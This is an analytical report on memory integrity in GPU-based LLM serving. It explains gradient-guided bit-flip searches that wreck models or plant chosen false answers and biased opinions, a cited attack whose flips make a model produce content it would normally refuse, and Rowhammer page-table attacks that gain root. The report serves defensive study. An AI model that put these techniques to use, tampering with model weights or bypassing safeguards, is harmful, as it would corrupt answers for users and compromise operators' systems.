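# Memory integrity in AI model serving and GPU inference

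## What a model server keeps in memory, and who could change it

Memory integrity is the property that stored bits change only when an authorised program changes them. For an AI model in service, those bits are the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produced), the program code that computes with them, and the working data of every request in progress. They are stored in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) and of the computer around it. A fault or an attack that changes them can change the model's answers or give someone control of the machine, even though the model file on disk is unchanged.

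Memory errors are an old problem. According to *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024), Google and Microsoft reported that these errors caused about 70% of the security issues they had addressed in their products. Most of the research had focused on programs that run on ordinary processors (CPUs), with much less on GPU programs.

Integrity differs from confidentiality, which fails when someone reads data without authorization, and from availability, which fails when the service stops. Someone who copies a model's weights out of GPU memory without authorization breaches confidentiality but doesn't affect the model's answers. Someone who changes a few weights breaches integrity, and the server may keep answering at its usual speed. One flaw can compromise both confidentiality and integrity, since whoever gains control of memory can usually read and write it.

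### The GPU and its memory

NVIDIA's *Programming Model* calls the CPU and the memory directly connected to it the "host", and the GPU and its own memory the "device". A GPU kernel is a function that runs on the GPU. This report always calls the core of the operating system, also known as a kernel, the "host kernel". A program on the host launches a GPU kernel and sets how many threads will run it. Each thread runs one copy of the function on its own piece of the data. The hardware runs threads in groups of 32, and a GPU can run thousands of threads at a time.

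These threads usually get their data from GDDR memory chips on consumer and workstation cards, and from HBM on data-centre accelerators, though cloud companies also rent out GDDR cards such as NVIDIA's RTX A6000. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how serving systems manage memory, gives 40 to 192 GB of HBM per GPU and a bandwidth of 1 to 5 terabytes per second. The type of memory matters for security because Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of memory cells flips bits in neighbouring rows, was first used to attack GPUs with GDDR6. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) knew of no demonstration on the HBM of server GPUs.

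Programs on the GPU normally use virtual addresses, which a memory management unit on the GPU translates into physical addresses by looking them up in a page table. The GPU driver, which is privileged software on the host, sets up a separate page table for each program. Two programs can share a GPU without reaching each other's data because neither program's page table has an entry that maps to the other's data.

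The page tables are stored in GPU memory, close enough to ordinary data to be worth attacking. Each entry holds a physical page number and some flags, including a read-only bit and two bits that choose between GPU memory and host memory. Changing a few bits in an entry can therefore direct a program to someone else's data. Guo and colleagues extracted the page tables of a GeForce RTX 3080 and found the read-only bit unset even on pages that held code. NVIDIA's published format has no bit to mark whether a page is executable. Most CPU systems don't allow a page to be both writable and executable, but Guo and colleagues found no such rule on the GPU, where they could overwrite code and execute data.

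### From the model file to GPU memory

Weights start as a file on disk. When a program reads the file, the operating system normally keeps the contents in its page cache, an area of host memory for recently used file data. Some programs map the file instead, so that its contents appear at addresses inside the program; *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) gives llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, as an example. Several programs can share the same page-cache copy. *UMLoad* (2026), which speeds up loading on machines where the CPU and GPU share physical memory, warns that evicting such pages can disrupt other processes that use the same file. A corrupted page in the cache could likewise reach every program that loads the model from it.

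A serving engine loads a model, schedules requests and returns outputs. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, runs one worker process per GPU to load the weights. vLLM's *Architecture Overview* gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters, roughly 810 GB of weights, split across 16 GPUs with 80 GB each, so that each worker builds only its own share of about 50 GB. If the operator has chosen quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, the worker can also convert them during loading. After the weights are split or converted, the bytes in GPU memory no longer match the file, so a checksum of the file cannot be used directly as a checksum of the running model.

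Asynchronous copies from host to GPU need page-locked memory, which the operating system will not move or swap to disk. NVIDIA's *Unified and System Memory* explains that a program can also map page-locked memory so that GPU kernels read and write it in place. The driver also loads the program's GPU code into GPU memory, and Guo and colleagues found part of NVIDIA's driver library next to that code in every program they inspected.

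The weights stay in GPU memory after they are loaded. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) reports that the weights of a 13-billion-parameter model take up about 65% of the memory on a 40 GB A100. Close to 30% goes to the KV cache, described below, and a small remainder to intermediate results and other data. A wrong bit in the weights persists until something reloads or repairs it, and it can affect any request whose computation uses that weight.

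### From the request to the output token

vLLM's API server process runs on the host and turns the text of each request into tokens, which are numbered pieces of words. The scheduler in the engine core process then decides which requests run in the next step and manages the memory they need. A server with four GPUs typically runs six processes: one API server, one engine core and four workers.

Most of a request's memory goes to the KV cache. For every token, each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector. The model uses these again for each later token, so the engine stores them. Kwon and colleagues give the example of the 13-billion-parameter OPT model, in which one token takes 2 vectors × 5,120 numbers × 40 layers × 2 bytes, or 800 KB. A request of 2,048 tokens takes about 1.6 GB.

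Engines of this type reserve one large buffer on the GPU and divide it into blocks. Gordic's *Inside vLLM* traces this process through the August 2025 code. A block holds 16 tokens by default, so a 17-token prompt needs two. The engine takes free blocks from a pool and records which request holds each one. It uses these records to build a block table on the host, then copies the relevant rows to the GPU before the computation starts.

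The block table resembles a page table, but the serving engine maintains it and the GPU's memory hardware does not enforce it. A wrong block number still leads to a valid address inside the big buffer, so the hardware raises no error. With prefix caching, requests that begin with the same text can share blocks. Later requests may read a shared block but must not overwrite it, and only the engine's bookkeeping enforces that rule.

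The GPU kernels then run the model. They read the weights, the block table and the cached vectors, write the new token's keys and values into the cache, and compute a score for every possible next token. The engine picks a token according to the request's sampling settings and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It converts the tokens back into text, which the API server streams to the user, and the request's blocks return to the pool.

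### Where GPU and host meet

A GPU can read and write host memory without involving the CPU, through direct memory access (DMA). The driver sets aside buffers in host memory for this, including buffers for message queues, memory fault reports, and semaphores that coordinate the GPU and the host. A hardware unit called the IOMMU restricts an attached device to the regions of host memory that the driver has opened to it. Without the IOMMU, a compromised GPU could reach all of host memory.

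Those open regions are also a weak point. Lin and colleagues found dozens of places where NVIDIA's driver read a value that the GPU had written and used it, unchecked, as a copy size, loop limit or array index. Because the driver runs inside the host kernel, a bad value in a permitted buffer can corrupt memory that the IOMMU stops the GPU from accessing directly.

On some newer machines the line between the two memories is thinner. NVIDIA's *Unified Memory* describes a logically combined page table for CPU and GPU on its Grace Hopper systems, where the GPU can access any memory of the host process that uses it. For a server with a separate NVIDIA GPU, the memory map looks like this:

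| What is in memory | Where | What changes it in normal running |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the model file | Page cache in host memory | The operating system, when it reads the file |
| Weights | GPU memory | The worker process, at loading |
| GPU code | GPU memory | The driver, at loading |
| GPU page tables | GPU memory, with a driver's copy on the host | The driver |
| KV cache | GPU memory, sometimes moved to the host | GPU kernels, at every step |
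| Block table | Host memory, copied to the GPU | The serving engine |
| Prompts, tokens and request queues | Host memory | The API server and engine core |
| Message queues and fault reports | Host memory open to the GPU | Management hardware on the GPU, and the driver |
| Driver state | Host kernel memory | The driver |

### Three effects of tampering

Tampering with this memory can change the weights, change the outputs while leaving the weights intact, or change control flow, the order in which a program executes its instructions. The distinction matters mostly for detection, because checking the weights can detect only the first kind of tampering.

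Altered weights are the best-known case. Guo and colleagues changed neural network weights through memory errors in GPU programs and, in the most severe cases, reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. Such changes persist in memory, so anyone who has a trusted hash of the loaded weights can detect them by comparing it with a hash of the current weights.

*KVGuard* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a vLLM bug that can make outputs wrong while the weights stay intact. Two requests shared a cached block for the words "It is". The scheduler moved one request's write position back into that block, and the entry for its next word, "job", overwrote the entry for "is". The other request, and every later one that reused the prefix, then read "job" instead of "is". Nothing crashed because the write landed inside the buffer, and a hash of the weights would still have matched.

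Lin and colleagues altered control flow on an RTX A6000 with its error-correcting memory switched off. They disabled a single branch instruction in cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, after the library had loaded into GPU memory. The accuracy of five image classifiers fell from between 57% and 80% to about 0.1%, which is chance level for the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet test. Running time changed by less than 7%. They call the attack stealthy, and it does evade weight checks and crash monitoring. But they had searched for the branch that did the most harm, so an operator who ran a few dozen images with known answers would notice at once. It remains open whether altering one instruction can produce a small, selective change in behaviour as easily.

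Changing a program's control flow can also matter more than changing the model's answers. Guo and colleagues used an out-of-bounds write, which lands outside the intended buffer, to make a GPU program run data they chose as code. An attacker who does this can do anything the program could do.

### Five attacker positions

The request sender has the least access, with only a network connection or an account and no code on the machine. The sender still chooses the length, content and timing of requests, which influence how the engine allocates and reuses memory. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (2026) presents GRIEF, a tool that sends overlapping requests to an engine and looks for failures. GRIEF found 15 vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, another open-source engine, and the engines' developers confirmed 10. In some cases, valid requests silently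 contaminated the output of others. Brachfeld (2026), writing for the University of Maryland, reports that one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session, a breach of confidentiality caused by the same kind of fault. Because valid requests can trigger such a fault, an ordinary customer could do so by accident.

A model supplier provides the file that the worker process loads, and needs no access to the running server as long as an operator downloads the file. The supplier threatens memory integrity when a malformed file causes the loading software to write to memory it should not. Harmful weights in the file do not violate memory integrity in the strict sense, because an authorised program put exactly those bits in memory.

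Co-tenants are other users whose programs run on the same physical GPU or host. They are allowed to run their own GPU kernels, under their own page tables. The GPU may switch between users in short time slices, or run kernels from several users at once through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service. In both cases, only the driver and the GPU's memory management unit protect the victim's weights from a co-tenant.

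The fourth position is unprivileged code on the same machine, such as a program run from a guest account on a workstation or a malicious package in a data scientist's notebook. It has almost the same technical access as a co-tenant. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) covers both attackers. The co-tenant tampers with another customer's data, while the local process tries to become root, the administrator of the whole machine. Giving each customer a separate GPU helps against the co-tenant but not against the local process.

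The operator, or anyone with physical access, starts with nearly all the access needed to change the server's memory. An administrator controls the host kernel and the driver, and through them the page tables and IOMMU settings that restrict everyone else's access. *GPUBreach* describes earlier work in which attackers with physical access rewrote a Thunderbolt controller's firmware, or plugged in a custom-built device, and attacked the host by DMA. When a customer rents a GPU or buys answers over the network, the provider is the operator. The customer can check the provider's system through attestation, a signed hardware statement of which firmware and software started.

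An attacker can gain more access than they started with. In the *GPUBreach* experiments, a program with ordinary user rights obtained a root shell even with the IOMMU enabled, which gave it much of the operator's power over the software. A company that trusts its administrators may therefore still have reason to care about defences against them, because an attacker could gain similar powers.

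## How changed bits in the weights change a model's answers

A flipped bit can barely change a weight or multiply it by more than 10^38, depending on which bit flips and how the model stores its numbers. Some flips crash the program and many have no visible effect. But researchers have found single flips that ruin a language model with billions of weights, and small sets of flips that make a model give a chosen false answer.

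### What one flip does to a number

Most models store their weights as floating-point numbers, which have a sign bit, an exponent that sets the size, and a fraction that holds the digits. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^(exponent − bias)

where the bias is 127 in the FP32 and BF16 formats and 15 in FP16. FP32 takes 32 bits per number. BF16 takes 16, because it keeps FP32's eight exponent bits but cuts the fraction from 23 bits to 7. FP16 also takes 16 bits, with five for the exponent and ten for the fraction.

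The weight 0.75 equals 1.5 × 2^−1, so FP32 and BF16 store its exponent as 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to give 254, so the weight becomes 1.5 × 2^127, or about 2.55 × 10^38. FP16 stores the exponent as 14, and the same flip adds 16, so the weight becomes 1.5 × 2^15, or 49,152.

INT8, a common format for quantized models, stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, which the program multiplies by a separate scale. The top bit counts for −128, so flipping it turns 3 into −125. With a scale of 0.01, the weight goes from 0.03 to −1.25. That is a large change, but flipping one bit of the stored number can't move the weight by more than 128 times the scale.

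| Format | Before | Top exponent bit flipped (top bit in INT8) | Lowest bit flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 0.75 | about 2.55 × 10^38 | 0.75000006 |
| BF16 | 0.75 | about 2.55 × 10^38 | 0.7539 |
| FP16 | 0.75 | 49,152 | 0.7505 |
| INT8 | 3 | −125 | 2 |

Flipping the top exponent bit has a different effect on larger weights. A weight of 2 or more already has a 1 in that position, so the flip shrinks it to practically zero. If the weight is at least 1 but less than 2, the flip sets every exponent bit to 1, a pattern reserved for special values. A weight of exactly 1 becomes infinity, and any other weight in that range becomes NaN ("not a number"). *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives about 3.1 × 10^38 for this flip on 1.5 in FP32, but the correct result is NaN.

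NaN values spread, because nearly any calculation that uses one produces another, and the program may stop with an error. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, tried an older attack that put no limit on the size of the change. In all three of their BF16 language models, the first flip ended the run. A huge weight that stays finite swamps the other terms in every sum it enters, which usually turns the answers into nonsense. Damage outside the weights can be just as obvious. In GGUF, a format that packs a whole model into one file, flips in the header or metadata left the model unable to run, as Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*

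A bit flip is harder to notice when the new value resembles the weights around it. Flipping the sign of 0.75 gives −0.75, and flipping its lowest exponent bit gives 1.5. Either could be an ordinary weight. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) accept a flip only if the new value lies between the smallest and largest weights in the same layer, so a check for extreme values would miss it. Most such flips are harmless, though. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, 500 sign flips left the Qwen-1.8B model 94% accurate at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

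### How attackers find the right bits

Random flips seldom hurt a large model, according to Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*. Most attacks therefore rely on gradient-guided bit search, which Rakin, He and Fan introduced in 2019. A weight's gradient measures how much the model's error, called the loss, changes when that weight changes slightly. Training uses gradients to reduce the loss. The attacker uses them to increase it, working on a private copy of the model:

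1. Run a small set of examples through the copy and compute the gradient of every weight.
2. In each layer, try flips on the weights with the largest gradients, measure the loss each time, and keep the most damaging flip.
3. Compare the best flips from all the layers and make the most damaging one permanent in the copy.
4. Repeat with the altered copy until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit on the number of flips.

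An attacker who wants a particular answer defines a loss that falls as that answer becomes more likely, then searches for bit flips that lower it. The search produces a list of bit positions.

Multiplying the gradient by the change in the weight gives a rough estimate of how each flip affects the loss. Suppose a weight has a gradient of 0.02 and a flip turns it from 0.75 to −0.75, a change of −1.5. The predicted loss falls by 0.03, so this flip would slightly improve the model. With a gradient of −0.02, the predicted loss would rise by 0.03 instead. These estimates are reliable only for small changes, and bit flips often change a weight by a large amount, so the attacker still has to try the candidate flips and measure the results.

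The *SBFA* search ranks weights by the size of their gradient times the largest change that one bit flip can cause while keeping the weight within its layer's normal range. It then tests the 100 highest-scoring flips. No permitted flip can change a weight by more than the layer's full range, so the search skips any weight whose gradient times that range is too small to reach the top 100. On Qwen3-14B, this reduced the number of weights to score from 14.8 billion to 15,569. The whole search took about 18 minutes on one A100 GPU, so anyone who has the weights can find the bits with little compute.

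### Breaking a model with a few flips

Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan tested this search on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. In BF16, one flip lowered every model's score to 0% on both of their main tests, MMLU and SST-2. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and SST-2 asks whether a sentence is positive or negative. Before the flip, Qwen3-14B had scored 77% on MMLU and 96% on SST-2. Each score covers 100 questions and is the best result for the attacker out of three runs.

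INT8 gave some protection. When the attack could change only the quantized weights, one flip pushed the score below chance in 11 of 14 tests. Gemma3-12B held up best, still scoring 43% on SST-2 after seven flips. But the quantization software used in the tests keeps some small parts of the model in floating point. Once the attack could also target those parts, one flip pushed the score below chance in every test.

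The label "sneaky" for this attack describes the changed weight, not the model's behaviour. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU, so a score of 0% suggests that the model has stopped giving usable answers. An operator who ran a few test questions would notice. However, protecting only the most sensitive part of the model would not prevent the attack. In BF16, between 8 and 53 different single-bit flips could each push a model below chance on MMLU. A search of Llama-3.1-8B that excluded its most vulnerable block of weights still found 18 such flips.

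This attack needs the victim's exact weights. Almalky and colleagues try to remove that requirement and the need for gradients. Their attacker knows only the victim model's architecture and has a public model that shares it. The attacker runs public text through the public model and picks the layer where the spread of the internal values changes most. The attacker then scores each weight in that layer by its size times the strength of its input signals, and tries flipping the top bit of the highest-scoring weights.

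In four models quantized to 4 bits, between 1 and 24 flips left every model near chance on MMLU. A single flip lowered Llama-2-7B's score from 39.5% to 23.5% and raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 13.8 to 665. In INT8, at most 16 flips were enough to ruin text generation.

The search picked nearly the same weights with each of four public datasets, which supports the claim that an attacker doesn't need the victim's data. The claim about secret weights has less support, because Almalky and colleagues searched and attacked the same public models. They did not test a model that its owner had fine-tuned (trained further on other data), although they expect the vulnerable positions to stay the same.

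### Planting false answers and opinions

A model that answers everything wrongly is easy to spot. The *TFL* paper describes two earlier attacks that leave a model's writing fluent. SilentStriker makes the model give wrong answers in natural language, and PrisonBreak makes it produce harmful content it would normally refuse by flipping fewer than 25 bits. Neither lets the attacker choose a false answer to a particular question.

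TFL flips bits in a model's weights to make it give a false answer to a chosen question. Its loss counts only the words of the false answer, and its search penalizes flips that harm the model's performance on unrelated text. The attack was tested on two questions, and the models then named John Adams or William Henry Harrison as the first US president and Mount Chimborazo as the world's highest mountain. This took 13 or 14 flips in Llama-3.1-8B, 7 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and 3 or 4 in Qwen3-8B, across INT8 and BF16.

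A false answer is easier to plant if the model already gives it a higher probability. Before the attack, Qwen3-8B had a loss of 7.5 for "William Henry Harrison", which corresponds to an average probability of about 1 in 1,800 per token. Planting that answer took one bit flip. "Sakiko", an unrelated Japanese name, had a loss of 15.4, or about 1 in 5 million per token, and took eight flips. Planting unrelated answers to both questions at once took 32 flips.

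Results from Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan suggest that the TFL attack damages a good deal of unrelated factual knowledge, although they say it does little harm to other answers. Their comparison leaves out the unmodified models, but in INT8 the Llama model scored 36% on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, after TFL and 61% after PrisonBreak's 50 flips. For Qwen3-8B, the scores were 48% and 68%. A routine test might catch this damage.

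The main experiments changed only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible token, so that layer is an obvious place to add protection. Excluding it from the search on Qwen3-8B raised the number of bit flips needed from 3 to 17 in INT8, but only from 4 to 5 in BF16.

*Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CogBias, an attack meant to shift a model's expressed opinions on topics where they could affect people's decisions. CogBias uses a sentiment classifier to score a text's attitude towards a brand or claim from −1 to 1. It then looks for bit flips that make the model's answers more positive about one side and more negative about the other, while limiting changes elsewhere. In the paper's examples, a shopping assistant's answers favour Coca-Cola over Pepsi, and a model's answers start to cast doubt on climate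 change.

The paper reports that in Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, a small number of flips significantly shifted answers on the chosen topics, with limited effects on other tasks. Product recommendations often have no single correct answer, so an operator would struggle to catch such a change by asking questions with known answers. The paper also offers a proof that only a few bits are sensitive enough to matter, but the proof comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it assumes that the gradient is zero for all but a small share of the weights.

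### Answers that do not end

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and picks the highest-scoring ones. Lin and colleagues looked for experts that are much more active when the model produces the token that ends an answer. They flipped bits in the router to lower those experts' scores, so the router stopped choosing them. The model then tended to keep writing, which raises the bill for customers who pay by the token.

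The attack flips three bits for each expert it targets. In Mixtral, targeting 37 experts (111 flips) made answers in a news classification task about 26 times as long, while accuracy fell only from 84% to 80%. Targeting two experts (six flips) tripled the length of those answers but lengthened conversation summaries by only 1%.

Some of the reported increases in answer length look more dramatic than they are. The normal answer to a classification question is very short, so a few extra sentences produce a huge percentage increase. The experiments stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens, and "infinite" generation in the paper means reaching such a limit. The headline increase of 5,912% comes from switching experts off by hand, without flipping any bits. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, bit flips aimed at 40 experts produced very long answers, but the text broke down on all four tasks.

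The result was clearer for GPT-OSS-20B, where an attack on 25 experts made news classification answers more than six times as long but lowered accuracy only from 80% to 79%. The attack harmed the model's summaries more, reducing a score for their overlap with human-written summaries by two thirds. A limit on output length would reduce the computation used for each long answer, but the changed bits would stay in memory and affect later requests.

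### From a list of bits to flips in memory

Each search produces a list of bits to flip. The attacker still has to make the hardware flip them, and most of these experiments skipped that step by editing the weights in software.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | Where the flips took place |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, *SBFA* | The exact weights | Simulated by editing weights |
| Almalky and colleagues, *Invisible Hands* | The architecture, plus a public model that shares it | Simulated by editing weights |
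| Guo and colleagues, *TFL* | The exact weights | Rowhammer on host memory, with no separate scores for physically altered models |
| Yan and colleagues, *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* | The exact weights, from a public download | The threat model assumes that the attacker can flip bits in hardware |
| Lin and colleagues, *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* | The exact weights | Simulated by editing weights |
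| Yan and colleagues, *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* | The target bit's position, plus a login on the machine | A claimed flip in host memory |

For TFL, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan used a server with A100 GPUs to search for bits to flip, then used Rowhammer on a desktop computer with two 4 GB modules of DDR3, an older type of host memory. They also tested one 8 GB DDR4 module. Even their smallest model would need about 16 GB in BF16, which uses two bytes per weight, so neither set of modules could have held a complete model. The hardware test shows that they could flip bits in host memory, but not that a served model would give the planted answers after a physical attack.

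Yan, Lu and colleagues make the stronger claim that one physical flip cut the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter GGUF model from 73.5% to 0%. The evidence is weak because they don't identify the memory module or describe any survey of which cells can flip, and their results list more than 61,000 flips for an attack on a single bit. They also say that the attacker needs no administrator rights, yet one of their methods loads a module into the host kernel, which normally requires those rights. The 2025 GPUHammer attack did flip bits in weights stored in a real GPU's memory, but those weights belonged to image classifiers.

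Rowhammer can flip bits only in memory cells that are weak enough, and the locations of these cells differ from one module to the next. In the *TFL* hardware test, about 5.49 million bits could flip, or roughly one in 12,500 if they were spread over all 8 GB of the DDR3 memory. A given bit of a weight would therefore usually sit in a cell that the attacker could not flip.

The direction of the flip matters too. About half of the weak cells in that test could flip from 0 to 1, and the other half from 1 to 0. The top exponent bit of 0.75 is a 0, so only a cell that flips from 0 to 1 could produce the enormous value in the table of number formats. An attacker who doesn't know the exact weights may have to guess which direction they need.

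Attackers can work around the location of weak cells by influencing where the data is stored. Operating systems allocate memory in pages, typically 4 KB (32,768 bits) on the host. The attacker tries to get the page holding the target weight placed where a weak cell lines up with the target bit. If the weak cells are evenly spread, the 2.74 million that flip from 0 to 1 would provide about 84 suitable pages for any one target bit.

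The odds are far worse on less vulnerable memory. With only ten weak cells of the right kind, the expected number of suitable pages is about 0.0003. Fifty alternative target bits, close to the most that SBFA found for any BF16 model on MMLU, would raise that number to only about 0.015. An attack that needs several flips may also have to place several pages correctly. The search chooses each flip for a model that already contains the earlier ones, so missing one could spoil the effect of the rest.

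Splitting or quantizing the weights during loading changes where each bit ends up, so an attacker needs more than a bit's position in the model file to find it in memory. A flip in host memory doesn't change weights already on the GPU, although a corrupted page cache could affect the next load. Lin and colleagues note that a system spread across several GPUs may keep a copy of the router on each one. The attacker would then have to flip the same bits in every copy, or corrupt the cached file before all the GPUs load it.

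Keeping the weights secret makes it harder to find which bits to change, but many services run models that anyone can download. Yan, Wang and colleagues cite methods that can identify which open model a service uses after only a few interactions. The attacker also needs to know the number format, since a list of bits for BF16 does not work for INT8. *Invisible Hands* proposes a method that might work on a model with private weights, but does not test it on a victim whose weights differ from those of the public model.

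## Rowhammer: flipping bits in GPU memory by repeated access

Rowhammer lets a program flip bits in memory it isn't allowed to write to, just by reading its own data rapidly. Researchers have studied it on host memory for more than a decade. In 2025 a team first demonstrated it on a separate graphics card, where it ruined image classifiers by flipping bits in their weights. Three papers from 2026 describe attacks on the GPU's page tables instead. Each attack gave an ordinary user's program control of all the GPU's memory and, from there, a route into the host.

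### Why repeated access flips bits

A memory chip stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor, called a cell. The cells form rows, and the rows form banks. Before the GPU can read from a row, the chip must activate the whole row, which copies it into the bank's row buffer. The buffer holds one row at a time, so switching between rows of the same bank makes the chip activate a row each time it switches. Each activation makes charge leak slightly faster from the cells in neighbouring rows, and if a cell loses too much charge, its bit flips.

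Cells also leak on their own, so the memory controller regularly sends refresh commands that restore the charge. In GDDR6 a command goes out every 1.9 microseconds on average and restores a small share of the rows. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, measured about 22 milliseconds for a full cycle on NVIDIA's RTX A6000. The attacker has to disturb a row enough times before its next refresh. A bank needs about 45 nanoseconds between activations, which sets a ceiling on the attempt:

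22 milliseconds ÷ 45 nanoseconds ≈ 490,000 activations per bank

The number of row activations needed to flip a bit has fallen as manufacturers have packed memory cells more tightly. It was about 139,000 in DDR3 host memory and 10,000 in DDR4. For the GDDR6 on the RTX A6000, *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) found typical values of around 11,000, far below the maximum possible between refreshes.

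Manufacturers therefore build a defence called Target Row Refresh into the chip. It looks for rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows and samples activations only at certain moments. Attackers get past it by mixing in reads of many decoy rows and timing the reads that cause bit flips. On DDR4, decoys without timing were enough to flip bits on roughly 30% of modern memory modules.

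### The first attack on a graphics card

GPUs looked harder to attack than CPUs. An attacker has to know which addresses lie in neighbouring rows of the same bank, but NVIDIA doesn't publish that layout or expose physical addresses, even to privileged software. Reading from GPU memory also takes about 300 nanoseconds, at least four times as long as on a CPU. A single thread that waited for each read could make only about 73,000 activations in 22 milliseconds, and would have to use many of them on decoys. Researchers also lacked open test equipment for GDDR6, so they couldn't study its built-in defence directly.

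In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues worked out the memory layout from timing, since two reads take longer when they need different rows of the same bank. They compensated for the slow memory by running many threads in parallel, which brought them close to the maximum access rate. On one RTX A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6, they flipped eight bits across four banks, with at least one flip in each. The card has 384 banks, so the same rate across all of them would give about 770 flips.

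The attacker and the victim took turns running on the same GPU, and both programs' data were in its memory. The attacker first hammered its own memory to find weak cells, then arranged for the victim's weights to occupy them. Some of the flips hit the top exponent bit of weights stored in FP16. The five image classifiers tested normally score between 57% and 80%, and a single flip reduced each one's accuracy by 56 to 80 percentage points, to nearly zero.

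### How many cards are vulnerable

Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and found that the eight flips GPUHammer produced on one card were not due to an unusually weak card. They flipped bits on 16 of 17 RTX A6000 cards, with an average of 1,032 flips per gigabyte of memory hammered and a range of 233 to 4,051. Much of the increase over GPUHammer came from better techniques. On the same four banks of one card, the GPUHammer code produced 11 flips and the new code produced 379.

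Of those 379 flips, 347 went from 0 to 1, the more damaging direction for a typical weight.

*GeForge*, by Wan, Guo and colleagues, extended the attack to the GeForce RTX 3060, a common desktop card, and caused more than 1,100 bit flips. Tom's Hardware puts the exact count at 1,171 and also reports 202 flips on an RTX A6000.

Some other GPUs have shown no bit flips so far. Hu and colleagues got none on eight cards of the newer RTX 6000 Ada model, and suspect a stronger defence inside the memory. Lin and colleagues, in *GPUBreach*, the third of the 2026 papers, saw none on a laptop RTX 3080 or an L4 server card. These results don't prove that the cards are safe, since the RTX A6000 also looked highly resistant until the techniques improved. Lin and colleagues add that NVIDIA's security notice of July 2025 indicates that four generations of its GPUs, from Ampere to Blackwell, may be affected.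 HBM has the same underlying weakness, and on a test bench, bits in HBM2 chips flipped after about 20,000 activations.

### Why a page table is a worse target than a weight

An attack on weights has to hit the right bit of the right number. At the average rate that Hu and colleagues measured, a 48 GB card would have about 50,000 weak cells, or roughly two in every 2 MB page. If the weak cells are evenly spread and the attacker can move the victim's data only by whole pages, the expected number of pages with a weak cell at the position of one particular target bit is about 0.003. GPUHammer worked because flipping any of a great many bits in an image classifier is enough for the attack.

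Page tables give the attacker much better odds and a bigger prize. Consider a page-table entry that holds physical page number 100, counting in pages of 2 MB. That page starts 200 MB into GPU memory. In binary, 100 is 1100100, and bit 3 (counting from zero on the right) is a 0. If Rowhammer flips it, the number becomes 1101100, or 108, and the same address now leads to memory 216 MB in. The mapping has moved by

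2^3 × 2 MB = 16 MB

The GPU's memory management unit translates the address as usual and raises no error. The attacker's program can now read and write the memory at the new location, even if it belongs to another user.

NVIDIA's entries store addresses in units of 4 KB, so the 16 MB jump comes from flipping bit 12 of the stored number. In the GPUBreach experiments, three of the nine usable flips produced this jump, and the largest moved the mapping by 32 GB.

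Access to one stray page is of little use by itself, so the attacker wants the altered entry to point to another page table. The attacker's program can then write page-table entries as if they were ordinary data and use them to reach any part of GPU memory, without further bit flips.

The GPU driver normally keeps page tables in a reserved area, away from users' data. When that area fills up, the driver takes more space from the same pool that supplies ordinary programs. All three attacks deliberately fill the reserved area so that new page tables end up beside memory the attacker can hammer.

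The attacker corrupts its own page tables, so it doesn't need to know anything about the victim's model. It can also fill the target area with page-table entries, and flipping any of many bits in an entry will work. In the GPUBreach experiments, 9 of 34 flips were usable, while Hu and colleagues reported that 9.2% of theirs were. In both cases, preparation took roughly two and a third hours per usable flip.

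The attacker has to prepare on the same card they intend to exploit, because the weak cells differ from card to card. After that preparation, GPUBreach took 17 seconds on average to gain control of GPU memory, and GDDRHammer took 63 seconds to reach host memory.

Write access to all of GPU memory makes the attacks on language models that need several exact flips more feasible, because an attacker can overwrite any weight it can locate, whether or not the memory cells are prone to flipping. The GPUBreach team tampered with image classifiers and, in a separate test, copied a language model's weights from a running server. They didn't try to make a language model give false answers by overwriting its weights.

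### What the IOMMU stops

A GPU page table is a tree in which directories point to the tables that contain the final mappings. GDDRHammer and GPUBreach corrupt an entry in a final table. GeForge corrupts an entry in the directory one level up, so that it points to a page of fake entries prepared by the attacker, which the GPU then uses as a page table. All three attacks gain the same control over GPU memory, but they differ in how they reach the host.

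| Attack | What the bit flip corrupts | Access with the IOMMU off | Host access with the IOMMU on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDRHammer (Hu and colleagues) | An entry in a last-level page table | All GPU and host memory | No |
| GeForge (Wan and colleagues) | An entry in a last-level page directory | All GPU and host memory, and a root shell | No |
| GPUBreach (Lin and colleagues) | An entry in a last-level page table | All GPU and host memory | Yes, a root shell through bugs in NVIDIA's driver |

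An attacker who can write page-table entries can change one to point to any address in host memory instead of GPU memory. If the IOMMU is off, the GPU accesses that address directly. Hu and colleagues used this to read and overwrite a secret belonging to another program on the CPU.

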